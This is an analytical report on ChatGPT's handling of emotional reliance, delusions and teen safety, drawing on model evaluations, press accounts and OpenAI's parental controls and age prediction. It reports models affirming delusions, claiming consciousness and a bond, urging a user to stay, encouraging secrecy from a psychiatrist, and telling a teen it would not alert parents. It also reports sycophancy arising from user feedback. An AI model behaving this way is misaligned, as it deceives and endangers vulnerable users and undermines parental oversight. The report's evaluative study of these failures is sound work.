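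The researchers gave this text to each model as though the model had written the chatbot's side itself, added a new message from Lee and recorded the reply. They repeated this with only the first 50 turns, and again with no earlier conversation. Each new message tested for a particular failure, such as returning Lee's love or advising him to cut off his family. Every model received twelve messages at all three lengths and four more only after the full conversation, for a total of 40 replies per model.

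Human raters scored each reply from 0 to 3 on ten qualities, without knowing which model had written it. The risk score averages the ratings for four harmful behaviors, such as accepting the delusion as true, and the safety score averages those for four protective ones, such as directing Lee to outside help.

| Earlier conversation | Risk, GPT-4o | Risk, GPT-5.2 Instant | Safety, GPT-4o | Safety, GPT-5.2 Instant |
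|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 1.71 |
| 50 turns | 1.50 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 2.71 |
| 116 turns | 2.12 | about 0.02 | 0.15 | about 2.6 |

(The two approximate values follow from GPT-5.2's overall averages, 0.12 for risk and 2.35 for safety.)

GPT-4o got worse as the conversation got longer, the weakness OpenAI had admitted after the Raine suit. GPT-5.2 instead became safer, apparently because Lee's earlier messages gave it evidence that he was ill. After the full conversation, GPT-5.2 reminded Lee that he had called it the only part of reality he was certain of, and described this as "a red flag for over-reliance". Its replies were weakest when it had no earlier messages from him. When Lee said in a first message that he was an administrator of the simulation, GPT-5.2 treated this as a metaphor and offered to help turn it into a creative manifesto. A test using only opening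 messages would therefore have made the two models look more alike than they are.

The gap between them is too large to be due to chance, but the study covers only one fictional man and, with few exceptions, one reply to each message. A single rater scored most of the replies. When three raters scored the same reply, they agreed well, but they may have recognized GPT-5.2 by its long, bulleted answers.

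This test used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which predates the April 2025 update by almost a year. Raters found its flattery mild (1.00 out of 3) and rated it the least warm of the five models. The comparison may well understate how much changed for someone who had been talking to the GPT-4o of spring 2025. The results also suggest that a model can be dangerous to someone like Lee without being especially affectionate, since GPT-4o did harm mostly by accepting whatever he wrote as true.

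GPT-5 Instant produced the model's side of the original conversation, in which a researcher led it into claiming consciousness and encouraging a delusion. OpenAI had already made it the default model in place of GPT-4o but had not yet released the October update. The result is consistent with the poor reliance score OpenAI gave the August version. Because the researcher steered the conversation on purpose, it doesn't show how often this happened to real users. The study also can't separate the effect of the October update from the effects of whatever OpenAI changed in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

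### Affection, other people and the invitation to stay

A total risk score mixes together behaviors that matter differently for emotional reliance. A model could refuse to say that it loves a user and still never mention his friends, or recommend his friends and then propose another hour of conversation. The replies in the study by Nicholls and colleagues allow a partial separation:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 Instant |
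|---|---|---|
| Does it claim feelings or a bond? | Not in a first message, but after 116 turns it claimed a consciousness born of "our shared resonance" | Almost never made misleading claims about itself (0.03 out of 3) |
| Does it point to other people? | Rarely (0.28 out of 3) | Reliably, once it had 50 turns of conversation |
| Does it invite the user to stay? | Not scored | Not scored |

The models differ clearly in their claims of affection. GPT-5.2 also refused to be Lee's only support, telling Lee, "I should never be the only thing holding you steady".

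The two models' replies differed just as much on Lee's relationships with other people. When Lee considered hiding his beliefs from his psychiatrist, GPT-4o approved and called their conversation "a sanctuary". When he declared his love to GPT-5.2, it replied that the connection he wanted deserved people who could "surprise you, misunderstand you sometimes, and still choose you". OpenAI had published a similar reply in October as an example for users who prefer AI to people, so the training on such examples probably worked. It may also have produced a stock phrase, since Nicholls and colleagues noticed that GPT-5.2 repeated its rhetorical moves and could sound as if it were following a manual.

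One reply is harder to dismiss as a stock phrase. Lee asked GPT-5.2 for a letter explaining the simulation to his family. The model refused to present the simulation as fact and instead drafted a letter telling them that his thoughts had become frightening and that he could not cope alone. A man in Lee's state might have rejected this letter, but it gave him something he could send.

The raters had no category for whether a reply encourages Lee to keep chatting, which would be awkward to score. The offer of a different letter prolongs the conversation for a good reason. But GPT-5.2 also answered an incoherent first message by offering to practice "holding categories together" with him, or to let them slip a little further, which is a bad reason to keep him chatting. Counting closing offers would treat the two alike. A more useful test would have the user say he is going to bed and check whether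 the model tries to prolong the conversation.

Nicholls and colleagues cite an analysis of real chat logs in which the chatbot often reciprocated when users expressed attachment, and much longer conversations followed. This is only an association, since users who express attachment might have talked longer anyway.

### Tests in the app and on a larger scale

Nicholls and colleagues accessed the models through the API, the connection software developers use, and gave them no system prompt. ChatGPT adds OpenAI's standing instructions, and sometimes memory and rerouting, so the same model may behave differently there.

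*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 through both the API and the chat interface, using 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Two research assistants and GPT-5 graded the conversations, and ChatGPT-5 did better than ChatGPT-4o in the chat interface. One research assistant wrote that ChatGPT-4o had claimed consciousness and told the user to "stay with me", a rare recorded case of a model openly asking a user to stay. A research assistant also remarked that ChatGPT-5 seemed to understand its position as a machine very well.

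The assistants' notes also show how uncertain such judgments are. One assistant first had the impression from ChatGPT-5's elaborate language that it was reinforcing a delusion, but found on closer reading that it kept repeating the same content. In another note, an assistant praised ChatGPT-4o's creativity and concluded that it didn't seem dangerous, despite its willingness to go deeper into the spiral. An automated grader may be more consistent, but according to Nicholls and colleagues, earlier research found that models used as judges overrate replies and miss failures that human experts notice. GPT-5 was also grading itself here, and it may miss its own faults.

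Transluce, the nonprofit that built its own tests, works on a much larger scale. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between dozens of models and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and measured 14 behaviors. To make the simulated users more realistic, OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their users' chats and gave Transluce anonymized patterns, but not the conversations themselves. Only the companies could provide this help, but if OpenAI's software misses a certain kind of troubled user, the simulation may lack that kind too.

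Transluce found leading models far less likely than earlier ones to explicitly encourage suicide or reinforce delusions. According to Digital Trends, GPT-5.6 Sol was also less likely to encourage unhealthy dependence. This is the outside result closest to what OpenAI means by emotional reliance. The press accounts give no rates, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

Most models in Transluce's test would still write a farewell note or a story about suicide for a user whose distress should have been apparent. Newer models more often mixed helpful and harmful behavior in the same reply, for example by suggesting that the user seek support and then providing the material he had requested. This is progress, because older models more often gave only the harmful part. But a reply about loneliness could have the same flaw if it recommended calling a friend and then assured the user that no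 friend would understand him as well as the model does.

### Tests built on real conversations

The newer models look worse when tested on real transcripts. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) built a test called DelusionEval from the chats of people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. They gave each model 589 conversation histories from 18 people and examined how it continued them. A company's later models were not always better than its earlier ones. Models also did worse with longer histories. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, models failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of cases, and in 41.1% when the researchers added 350 more earlier messages.

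This seems to contradict the result for GPT-5.2, which improved with a longer history. Both can be right, because the 30.0% and 41.1% figures combine many models, and GPT-5.2 could be an exception. Lee may also have been an easy case, because his researcher wrote him to show recognizable symptoms, while a real person's delusion may be scattered among questions about physics and requests to edit an email. The finding is a good reason not to assume GPT-5.2's scores with Lee would hold for everyone.

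*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyzes what chatbots wrote to 19 people who came to harm, using logs of about 391,000 messages in 4,761 conversations. The median conversation had 14 messages but the mean was about 82, so a few very long conversations must account for much of the text. GPT-4o was the model in 81.0% of the chats and GPT-5 in 11.8%. GPT-4o was the default model for fifteen months, which gave people far more time to come to harm while using it, so these shares don't measure the models' relative danger. The researchers had too little data to compare the two, but they found that GPT-5 still exhibited sycophancy.

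Clinicians found the same when they tested ChatGPT-5 by hand. According to eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds*, a psychiatrist and a psychologist played patients with various conditions. When one claimed to be the next Einstein and to have discovered something called "Digitospirit", ChatGPT-5 went along with it and offered to model related cryptocurrency investments. These conversations are too few to establish a failure rate, but they are evidence that replacing GPT-4o did not by itself end the problem.

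None of these tests measures what happens to people afterwards. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), researchers sent the same 30 messages, meant as one a day, to 15 models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. The simulated user gets worse regardless of the model's replies, so the test can't show whether a good reply would help. An audit in *Nature Medicine* included simulated users with insecure attachment, who are closer to the people at risk of emotional reliance, but its conversations lasted ten turns at most, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*.

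*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) drew on 185 real-world reports, but such a collection starts with people who believe a chatbot harmed someone and leaves out everyone whom the same model helped or left unaffected. To find out whether safer replies improve people's lives, researchers would have to randomly assign similar people to different versions of the model and ask them about their friends and sleep some months later. OpenAI already assigns users to versions in its A/B tests, so it would mainly need to add the follow-up questions.

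### What OpenAI's staff found about relationship advice

In the leaked internal document behind the 15% figure for life advice, OpenAI's staff also criticize ChatGPT. Kashmir Hill of the *New York Times* wrote about the document on 29 November 2026, according to Clubic's *Près de 15% des conversations avec ChatGPT portent sur des conseils*. The group responsible for the model's behavior had found that ChatGPT could amplify users' emotions, began analyzing problems before it had enough context, and gave firm answers to questions nobody can answer, such as whether a partner will fall in love with the user again. Staff also acknowledge in the document that ChatGPT's relationship advice can make things worse, according to Infobae's *Uno de cada siete chats de ChatGPT pide consejos de vida* (2026).

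Staff had little reason to exaggerate faults in their own product, which makes the criticism credible. How widespread the faults are is less clear. Infobae points out that the figures don't show how many people ask for such advice or whether they act on it, and the press accounts don't include which model the staff examined or how often it failed.

The criticized behavior is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's August 2025 promise that ChatGPT would ask questions about personal decisions and leave the verdict to the user. A model that predicts whether a partner's love will return is giving a verdict based on less evidence than a friend would have. The faults also fall outside the three behaviors that bear most directly on reliance. ChatGPT can make a woman certain that her suspicion of her boyfriend is right without claiming to love her or asking her to stay in the conversation, so a test for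 possessive replies would not detect the problem.

According to the document's figures, about 7% of all conversations concern problems with other people. Even if ChatGPT made those problems worse in only a small fraction of these conversations, it could damage more relationships this way than through users' attachment to it.

An OpenAI spokeswoman told the *Times* that the company had worked with mental health experts to develop a test of how new versions of ChatGPT answer difficult questions about relationships. Anthropic has reported that its own chatbot, Claude, agreed too readily with the user in one of four conversations about relationships, according to Ámbito's *Cerca del 15 % de los chats de ChatGPT piden consejos de vida*. The accounts of the leaked document give no such rate for ChatGPT.

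Users may rate unfounded reassurance highly, as they do flattery, because someone hoping to hear that an ex will come back is unlikely to give a thumbs-up to an honest "I can't know."

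## Parental controls, distress alerts and age prediction for teenagers

ChatGPT uses the same models for teenagers as for adults, but under stricter rules, and OpenAI may alert a parent if a teenager's conversation turns to suicide. OpenAI introduced parental controls and these alerts in September 2025, published rules for users under 18 in December, and began estimating users' ages in January 2026. In August 2026 it combined these protections with study tools under the name ChatGPT for Teens.

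Sam Altman described emotional overreliance as a "really common thing" with young people, according to *Meet OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn't talk about sex or suicide* (Ortutay, 2026). OpenAI's estimate of how many users are emotionally attached to ChatGPT doesn't separate teenagers from adults, so it can't be used to confirm or refute his claim.

### Safety, privacy and freedom

Altman (2025), in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, described the reasoning behind the system as a conflict between three principles. He compared the privacy of talking to an AI with that of talking to a doctor or lawyer, and argued that the law should protect such conversations equally well. He made exceptions for automated monitoring of serious misuse and for human review of the gravest risks, such as threats to someone's life. He also wanted adults to have the freedom to use ChatGPT as they like within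 broad limits, including for flirtatious talk or help with a story that depicts a suicide.

For teenagers, Altman put safety ahead of privacy and freedom. ChatGPT would not flirt with them or discuss suicide or self-harm, even in fiction. If a minor was thinking about suicide, OpenAI would try to reach the parents, and if it couldn't, it would contact the authorities in case of imminent harm.

OpenAI has to work out which users are teenagers in order to treat them differently, so it analyzes how everyone uses ChatGPT and asks some adults for identification. Altman acknowledged that adults lose some privacy as a result and called it a worthy tradeoff.

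Ranking safety above privacy does not account for the ways privacy can keep a teenager safe. A girl who knows her parents may get an alert might confide in nobody. If her father is violent, an alert could put her in more danger, and Altman's post does not address that case. The ban on suicide in fiction also means that ChatGPT may not help a 17-year-old who wants to write a story about a friend's suicide.

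### What a linked parent can control

Parental controls work only if parent and teenager link their accounts. Either can send the invitation, and the other has to accept it. Either can also end the link at any time, though OpenAI notifies the parent if the teenager does so. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, a help page, lists about a dozen settings as of late November 2026. The following have the most to do with attachment and privacy:

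| Setting | Default | What the parent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet hours | Off | Block ChatGPT at chosen times |
| Saved memories | On in most places | Stop ChatGPT from using stored facts about the teenager |
| Voice mode | On | Remove spoken conversation |
| Reduced sensitive content | On | Turn off a filter that covers romantic roleplay, among other things |
| Use of chats to improve models | On | Keep the teenager's conversations out of training |

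Turning off memory probably makes ChatGPT less appealing as a confidant, because it no longer remembers a quarrel the teenager described last week. It also makes ChatGPT less convenient for schoolwork. Quiet hours are the strictest control, since they close the app at night, when a lonely teenager may be most likely to keep talking. But testers from Common Sense Media got around them by changing the device's time zone.

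Parents cannot read conversations, see the chat history or follow activity in real time. This makes sense because a teenager who expects a parent to read everything can switch to a chatbot without such controls. The help page also lists no report of total use. A weekly count of hours would reveal far less than a transcript, and it would help a parent who has noticed that their teenager no longer sees friends.

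The larger problem is that many families may never link accounts. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit OpenAI consulted on the controls, called them a good starting point in OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025). A year later, Torney and Radesky wrote in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that parental controls don't help most families, because people don't understand or adopt them. They asked how many parents and teenagers had linked their accounts. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told Ortutay that the company wants ChatGPT to be safe for teenagers "even if you don't use parental controls". That is the right aim, since teenagers whose parents pay little attention may be more drawn to a chatbot and less likely to have a linked account.

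### How an alert reaches a parent

Distress alerts also require the parent's and teenager's accounts to be linked. Software looks for signs that a teenager might be thinking about self-harm, and a small team of trained people reviews the cases it finds. If they see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message or phone notification. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, said that the reviewers are full-time employees and that the company aims to notify parents within an hour of the message, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*. The alert describes the type of concern and may suggest where to find help, but includes nothing from the conversation.

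OpenAI has since added other reasons for alerting parents. In July 2026 it began telling them when it closes a teenager's account over violent threats or acts. It added alerts about eating disorders on 10 September, more than three weeks after announcing them. By the end of November it was gradually introducing notices for when ChatGPT ends a conversation or suspends an account over a serious concern about violence.

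The plan to involve the police is less clear. Altman wrote in September 2025 that OpenAI would contact the authorities if it couldn't reach a parent and harm was imminent. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025), published the same day, said only that the company "may involve law enforcement". Two weeks later, OpenAI was still working out the process. The help page from November 2026 doesn't mention this step and advises parents to call emergency services themselves.

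As with Trusted Contact, emotional reliance alone does not trigger an alert. If a 15-year-old tells ChatGPT every night that she needs nobody else, her parents will not be alerted unless she also mentions self-harm, disordered eating or violence. Leaving reliance out is defensible on privacy grounds, and parents can often notice when a child has stopped going out.

### How OpenAI estimates age

Parental controls and stricter rules don't protect a 14-year-old who claims to be 20. OpenAI therefore began estimating the ages of users on its consumer plans in January 2026, according to its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). The rollout was to reach the European Union some weeks later, according to Reuters' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026).

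According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the software bases its prediction on the general topics a person discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT, how they use it and how long the account has existed. The prediction can override the date of birth given at registration. It may also change, so an adult who has used the ordinary version for months can later be classed as a teenager. She then gets an email and a prompt to verify her age.

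Persona, an outside company, does the verification. Depending on the country, it asks for a live selfie, an official identity document or both, and deletes them within seven days. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate, but not the image. After a successful check, OpenAI removes the teen protections and stops predicting that person's age. Adults who don't want OpenAI to infer their age from their conversations can therefore avoid it only by giving Persona a selfie or identity document, and only if verification is available for their account.

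An age-prediction system that finds more teenagers usually misclassifies more adults too. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 100 of 1,000 accounts registered to adults actually belong to teenagers. A cautious system that finds 80 of the teenagers and wrongly flags 5% of the 900 adults would move 45 adults to the teen version. A stricter one might find 90 teenagers but flag 10% of the adults, so 90 of the 180 people it moved would be adults. According to The Next Web, OpenAI had not disclosed how accurate its system was in testing when it launched ChatGPT for Teens, so outsiders don't know how it has balanced finding teenagers against misclassifying adults.

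In September 2025 OpenAI promised to use the under-18 version whenever it was unsure of a user's age or had incomplete information. Its practice in 2026 seems weaker. The company said that a prediction can take up to two weeks (Fried, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says*). Until then, users get extra content protections, but these are weaker than those in ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI has incomplete information about new accounts, so its original promise would have put them in the under-18 version from the first day. That would have annoyed millions of new adult users, which probably explains the compromise.

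Common Sense Media tested the age prediction system with several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 different prompts in more than 160 chats, about puberty, locker combinations, middle-school homework and needing a ride from their parents. They also told ChatGPT that they were 13. It acknowledged this, but none of the accounts moved to the teen version.

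OpenAI answered that it deliberately relies on several signals instead of accepting a stated age. Seven days is also less than its two-week limit, so the test doesn't prove that the accounts would have stayed in the adult version forever. But OpenAI's answer justifies doubting a claim to be an adult better than a claim to be a minor, because a 13-year-old has an obvious reason to say he is 30, while few adults would say they are 13 except in a joke or a story. OpenAI could apply the teen protections as soon as someone claims to be a minor and remove them if later signals suggest the person is an adult. Otherwise, a parent who sees ChatGPT address her son as a 13-year-old may assume that the protections are on.

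### What ChatGPT may not say to a teenager

OpenAI's first under-18 rules, from December 2025, applied to teenagers in general and included a ban on romantic roleplay. In August 2026 OpenAI tightened the part about relationships. Under the new rules, ChatGPT should not use romantic language with a teenager, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings, consciousness or a body. Allison Mishkin, OpenAI's head of child development, told Ortutay that staff had tried to identify the cues from a model that might lead a teenager to "develop a relationship to it".

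Unlike the rules for adults, the rules for teenagers restrict how ChatGPT behaves as a companion. They are easier to apply and test because ChatGPT doesn't first have to find out whether a teenager is neglecting her friends.

The Model Spec's rule on ChatGPT calling itself a friend is looser than OpenAI's public description of it. Jonas said that the model "shouldn't call itself a friend". *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the full version of the Common Sense Media assessment that also counted break reminders, quotes the Model Spec's rule, under which ChatGPT should take extra care not to "initiate relational framing", for example by "proactively" calling itself a friend. If a teenager writes "you're my best friend", the teenager has initiated the framing, and the quoted rule alone doesn't establish whether ChatGPT may agree. Teenagers who are attached to ChatGPT are the most likely to write such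 a message.

The settings may also work against the rules. Teenagers can choose a "friendly" style and turn up ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI says such options make the app feel personal without blurring the line between a tool and a relationship. Torney and Radesky doubt this, because a warm voice can affect a teenager emotionally however the model describes itself. Their doubt is reasonable, but nobody has tested it on teenagers using these settings. Common Sense Media left the style settings out of its assessment. The trial by Fang and colleagues found no significant effect from a more engaging voice, but it included only adults.

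### ChatGPT for Teens and its first outside test

ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched on 18 August 2026, is a set of instructions, filters and features within ChatGPT, not a separate app or model. It applies to anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17 or is estimated by the software to be under 18. Besides the protections already described, it includes an introduction for new users, a warning before they share sensitive images, and tools that guide students through homework.

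Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT on teen accounts between 13 July and 17 August, then repeated the same prompts between 25 August and 28 September. It used more than 4,000 prompts in total. On 7 October it rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until independent tests show that the protections work.

This assessment is more useful than most because the testers repeated the same prompts, which shows how the responses changed. The testers could not tell how much of the change came from the new mode, because OpenAI may also have updated the underlying model between the two periods. They also tested only in the San Francisco Bay Area, left out voice conversations, and did not measure how well their raters agreed.

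Under Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, a severe harm can determine the overall verdict regardless of a product's strengths, and products should detect at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures. ChatGPT fell short of 95% both before and after the launch. It generally did not provide self-harm methods or food-restriction plans, and it refused every explicitly romantic or sexual roleplay in the test. The "Unacceptable" verdict therefore means that ChatGPT missed too many emergencies, and the rating would probably have been the same without the new mode.

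The institute within Common Sense Media that ran the test gets part of its funding from the OpenAI Foundation, according to Engadget. It also gets funding from other companies whose products it assesses, and says that it alone controls its results. In January 2026, Common Sense Media and OpenAI had announced that they would work together on young people's safety. These ties would be more worrying if the verdict had been mild. Common Sense Media also campaigns against AI companions for minors, which may make it a harsher judge, so the detailed results deserve more attention than the label.

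#### The dispute over alerts

The most alarming result was that no parent account received an alert, even though every conversation contained explicit statements about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. Testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent account, and posed as four teenagers in crisis. One was Amara, a 14-year-old who had lost her mother, lived with an abusive father and asked for a plan to end her life. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour.

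OpenAI objected that most of the testing may have come too early. Accounts need to be linked for about three hours before alerts can go out. The company also mentioned a possible technical fault, according to Engadget. The testers checked and found that some of their accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. They stood by their conclusion but did not publish how many accounts were in each group.

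That number matters, though perhaps less than OpenAI suggests. Suppose only four accounts had been linked long enough. If each alert had an independent 80% chance of working, the chance of all four failing would be 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. If each had a 50% chance, it would be about 6%. So if alerts failed on even a few valid accounts, that would be evidence against a dependable system, unless one technical fault affected them all.

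The objection also points to a weakness in the alerts, which don't work for the first few hours after a parent links accounts with a teenager. A mother who links them after finding a worrying note might assume that OpenAI is already watching. OpenAI updated its help pages to mention the delay only after it had seen the assessment.

Two other accounts, which testers used for weeks, did produce alerts. One, tested before the launch, received 990 prompts, including 541 that child psychiatrists had judged to call for crisis resources. It produced two alerts, one three hours and the other three days after the first serious disclosure. The other account, tested after the launch, received 450 prompts, 251 of them serious, and produced two alerts within an hour of testing on those topics. The alerts seem to have become faster, though four are too few to be sure.

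Common Sense Media concluded that alerts depend on an account's accumulated history instead of the severity of a message. If so, a teenager who has used ChatGPT only for homework would be poorly protected in her first crisis. But the accounts with long histories had also been linked for a long time, so OpenAI's explanation would account for the same pattern. Only new accounts with links older than three hours can distinguish between the two explanations, which is another reason to publish how many there were.

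ChatGPT told a tester using a linked account for a 16-year-old that it would not contact the parents, although alerts were on, which is worrying whichever explanation is right. The statement may be literally true, because OpenAI's staff decide whether to send an alert, but a teenager would take it as a promise of secrecy. It undermines the trust that Altman's principle of privacy was meant to protect, and a parent's questions the next day would make the betrayal obvious.

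#### Fewer hotlines, more trusted adults

For the test of crisis replies, psychiatrists selected 201 prompts that called for outside help. The table shows how often ChatGPT's replies on accounts for 13-year-olds included each kind:

| The reply includes | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific type of professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
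| Any of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The fall in hotline referrals amounts to about 20 prompts, more than chance would usually produce. The fall from 77% to 74% is about six prompts and could easily be chance. ChatGPT probably did refer users to hotlines and professionals less often, but the evidence that it left more teenagers without any resource is weak.

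The change also varied greatly by topic. Replies about depression included a hotline in 63% of cases before the launch and 3% after it. For suicide and self-harm, the share fell from 88% to 77%, and for substance use it rose from 4% to 58%. ChatGPT also offered crisis resources for 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, none of which needed them.

According to Fried, OpenAI said its own, larger dataset showed that more hotline resources reached users under 18 over the period. This and the testers' results could both be true, since real teenagers write different messages from the testers. The increase could also mean that more teenagers were in crisis when school resumed. To rule that out, OpenAI would have to publish the share of serious conversations in which a hotline appeared.

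The shift toward trusted adults should help with emotional reliance, because a grandmother or teacher can offer the lasting company that a hotline can't. The drop in questions is harder to welcome. Before the launch, nearly every reply to these prompts contained a question, often a safety check such as whether the teenager felt faint, but afterwards only 13% did. ChatGPT still closed with invitations to continue, and told one tester with signs of psychosis, "You can keep talking with me about what you're noticing." If OpenAI cut the questions to make ChatGPT less engaging, it lost useful safety checks without removing these invitations.

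ChatGPT also asked a tester which of two answers they preferred, deep in a conversation in which the tester had described hearing voices and going four days without sleep. This kind of feedback helped make GPT-4o sycophantic in April 2025. A teenager who believes he receives secret messages might well prefer the answer that treats them as real. OpenAI could fix this quickly by turning off such requests whenever its software detects a crisis.

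#### Talk between friends

Common Sense Media also ran 168 prompts about everyday teenage life on accounts for a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old. Most replies were practically the same before and after the launch, some nearly word for word. ChatGPT named deep blue as its favorite color, said it liked how the conversation could jump between topics, and agreed to talk all night, adding a note about sleep.

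These examples differ in importance, and a favorite color is unlikely to harm anyone. Torney also objected to phrases such as "I'm so glad you told me" in conversations about distress, because they imply feelings. A literal reading of the rules supports him, but a reply without any such phrase could seem cold to a frightened child. OpenAI would have to find kind wording that doesn't claim an emotion, perhaps "It took courage to write that."

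ChatGPT failed more seriously when testers wrote that their friends thought they talked to it too much. It acknowledged the concern and added, "You don't have to stop talking to me." It gave this answer both before and after the rules were tightened. ChatGPT reliably suggested turning to a trusted adult when the risk came from someone else, such as an aggressive brother, but rarely when the risk was attachment to ChatGPT itself.

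GPT-6 Astra's improvement on OpenAI's own under-18 reliance test is compatible with the outside result, because a model can avoid forbidden statements more often in difficult cases and still talk like a friend in ordinary conversation. Common Sense Media published examples but no overall failure rate for friend-like talk, so it is hard to say how many of its test replies were as bad as the one about worried friends.

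OpenAI's help pages show few changes in response to the assessment. OpenAI now warns parents of the delay after linking, and by late November it had added the notices about ended conversations and suspensions. The list of what an alert contains still doesn't include the time of the conversation, which Common Sense Media had asked for. The help pages would not show whether OpenAI has improved ChatGPT's replies.

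### The influence of governments

OpenAI announced parental controls on 2 September 2025, a week after the Raine family sued. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, opened its inquiry into chatbots and minors on 11 September, so the inquiry can't have prompted the controls. It may have hastened the announcement of the age prediction plan five days later, but such a system takes longer than that to design. OpenAI credited the attorneys general of California and Delaware with helping to inform its approach, so their influence is better documented.

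Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the following month the company extended its parental alerts to cover violence. In its July post, OpenAI credited advice from Moonshot, an organization that works to prevent online violence, and did not mention the suit. The timing at most suggests a link between the suit and the change.

A California law may have shaped ChatGPT's reminders for teenagers. SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbots to remind users known to be minors at least every three hours that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. ChatGPT's reminders for teenagers now contain both messages. However, OpenAI had introduced break reminders before the law passed, and it could argue that a general assistant is not a companion chatbot.

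Common Sense Media found personalized advertising and marketing measurement on by default in OpenAI's new teen accounts, although it saw no advertisements there. Another California law will require OpenAI to turn such settings off for teenagers in the state and keep them off even if a teenager unlinks from a parent. This would protect children whose parents have never opened the parental controls, provided that OpenAI knows they are children.

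## The withdrawal of GPT-4o and the reaction of its users

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT for a few days in August 2025 and permanently in February 2026. Adults who were attached to the model lost access to it, whereas the stricter rules for teenagers let them keep using ChatGPT. Many of these adults protested in public, so outsiders know more about their attachment than about most users', although the evidence is mainly posts on X.

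### Removal, return and retirement

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, leaving users no way to switch back. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, longer than any model since the original one. During the launch presentation, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy.

OpenAI reversed the withdrawal after about a day. On 8 August Altman announced that GPT-4o would return for subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, which cost $20 a month (Digitpatrox, *ChatGPT-4o is coming back after massive GPT-5 backlash*, 2025). He conceded that OpenAI had "for sure underestimated" how much people cared about some of the model's qualities (quoted in TechRadar, *So many ChatGPT users have said they're missing the older GPT-4o model*). He also said that the company would "watch usage" to decide how long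 to keep it (Roth, *OpenAI Reintroduces GPT-4o in ChatGPT After User Backlash Over GPT-5*).

On Tuesday 12 August, a date inferred from SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025), Altman widened the offer by adding GPT-4o to the model menu for everyone with a paid plan. He promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed it again. The word "default" in VentureBeat's headline, *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*, refers to the menu, which showed GPT-4o by default. GPT-5 remained the default model, and people on the free plan did not get GPT-4o back.

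*OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reports that Altman had also promised to make GPT-5 warmer and easier to customize. OpenAI changed GPT-5's tone in mid-August, released the more conversational GPT-5.1 in November, and made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational on 22 January 2026. By then, users could choose a "Friendly" style and adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm. These changes were a reasonable response to the complaints, but they were in tension with the work on emotional reliance, since GPT-5.1 Instant scored worse on OpenAI's reliance test than the model it replaced.

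On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on 13 February. It gave three reasons: newer models had the personality and creative support that users had asked for, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and retiring old models let the company focus on the models most people use.

When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, it did not give safety as a reason or mention emotional reliance, sycophancy or the lawsuits. Particle.news nevertheless ran the headline *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o, Citing Safety Risks*, and its summary attributed to Fidji Simo, a senior OpenAI executive, the claim that newer models deter unhealthy attachment. OpenAI had made a similar claim in August 2025, when it listed less emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o.

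### What 0.1% means

The low figure is consistent with Altman's warning that how long OpenAI kept GPT-4o available would depend on usage. But it is a poor measure of how many people wanted the model, because OpenAI offered it only to paying users, who had to select it themselves.

Suppose one user in 20 had a paid plan (an invented figure). Then 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose GPT-4o. The daily count also misses people who used the model only on some days. If each person who used GPT-4o chose it two days a week, the weekly count would be three and a half times the daily one. If the service had 500 million daily users, also an invented figure, 0.1% would still be 500,000 people.

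The figure is close to OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show heightened attachment, but the two groups may be mostly different people. A novelist may have kept GPT-4o for its dialogue, and someone attached to ChatGPT may have moved to GPT-5 without complaint.

### Three studies of the protest

The protest on X used the hashtag #keep4o. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025), the earliest study of it, covers 150 posts from the first two days, half of them in Japanese. Naito and a language model each assigned every post to one of six categories. Emotional attachment was the main subject of 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. Only six of the 150 posts were mainly about how well the models performed.

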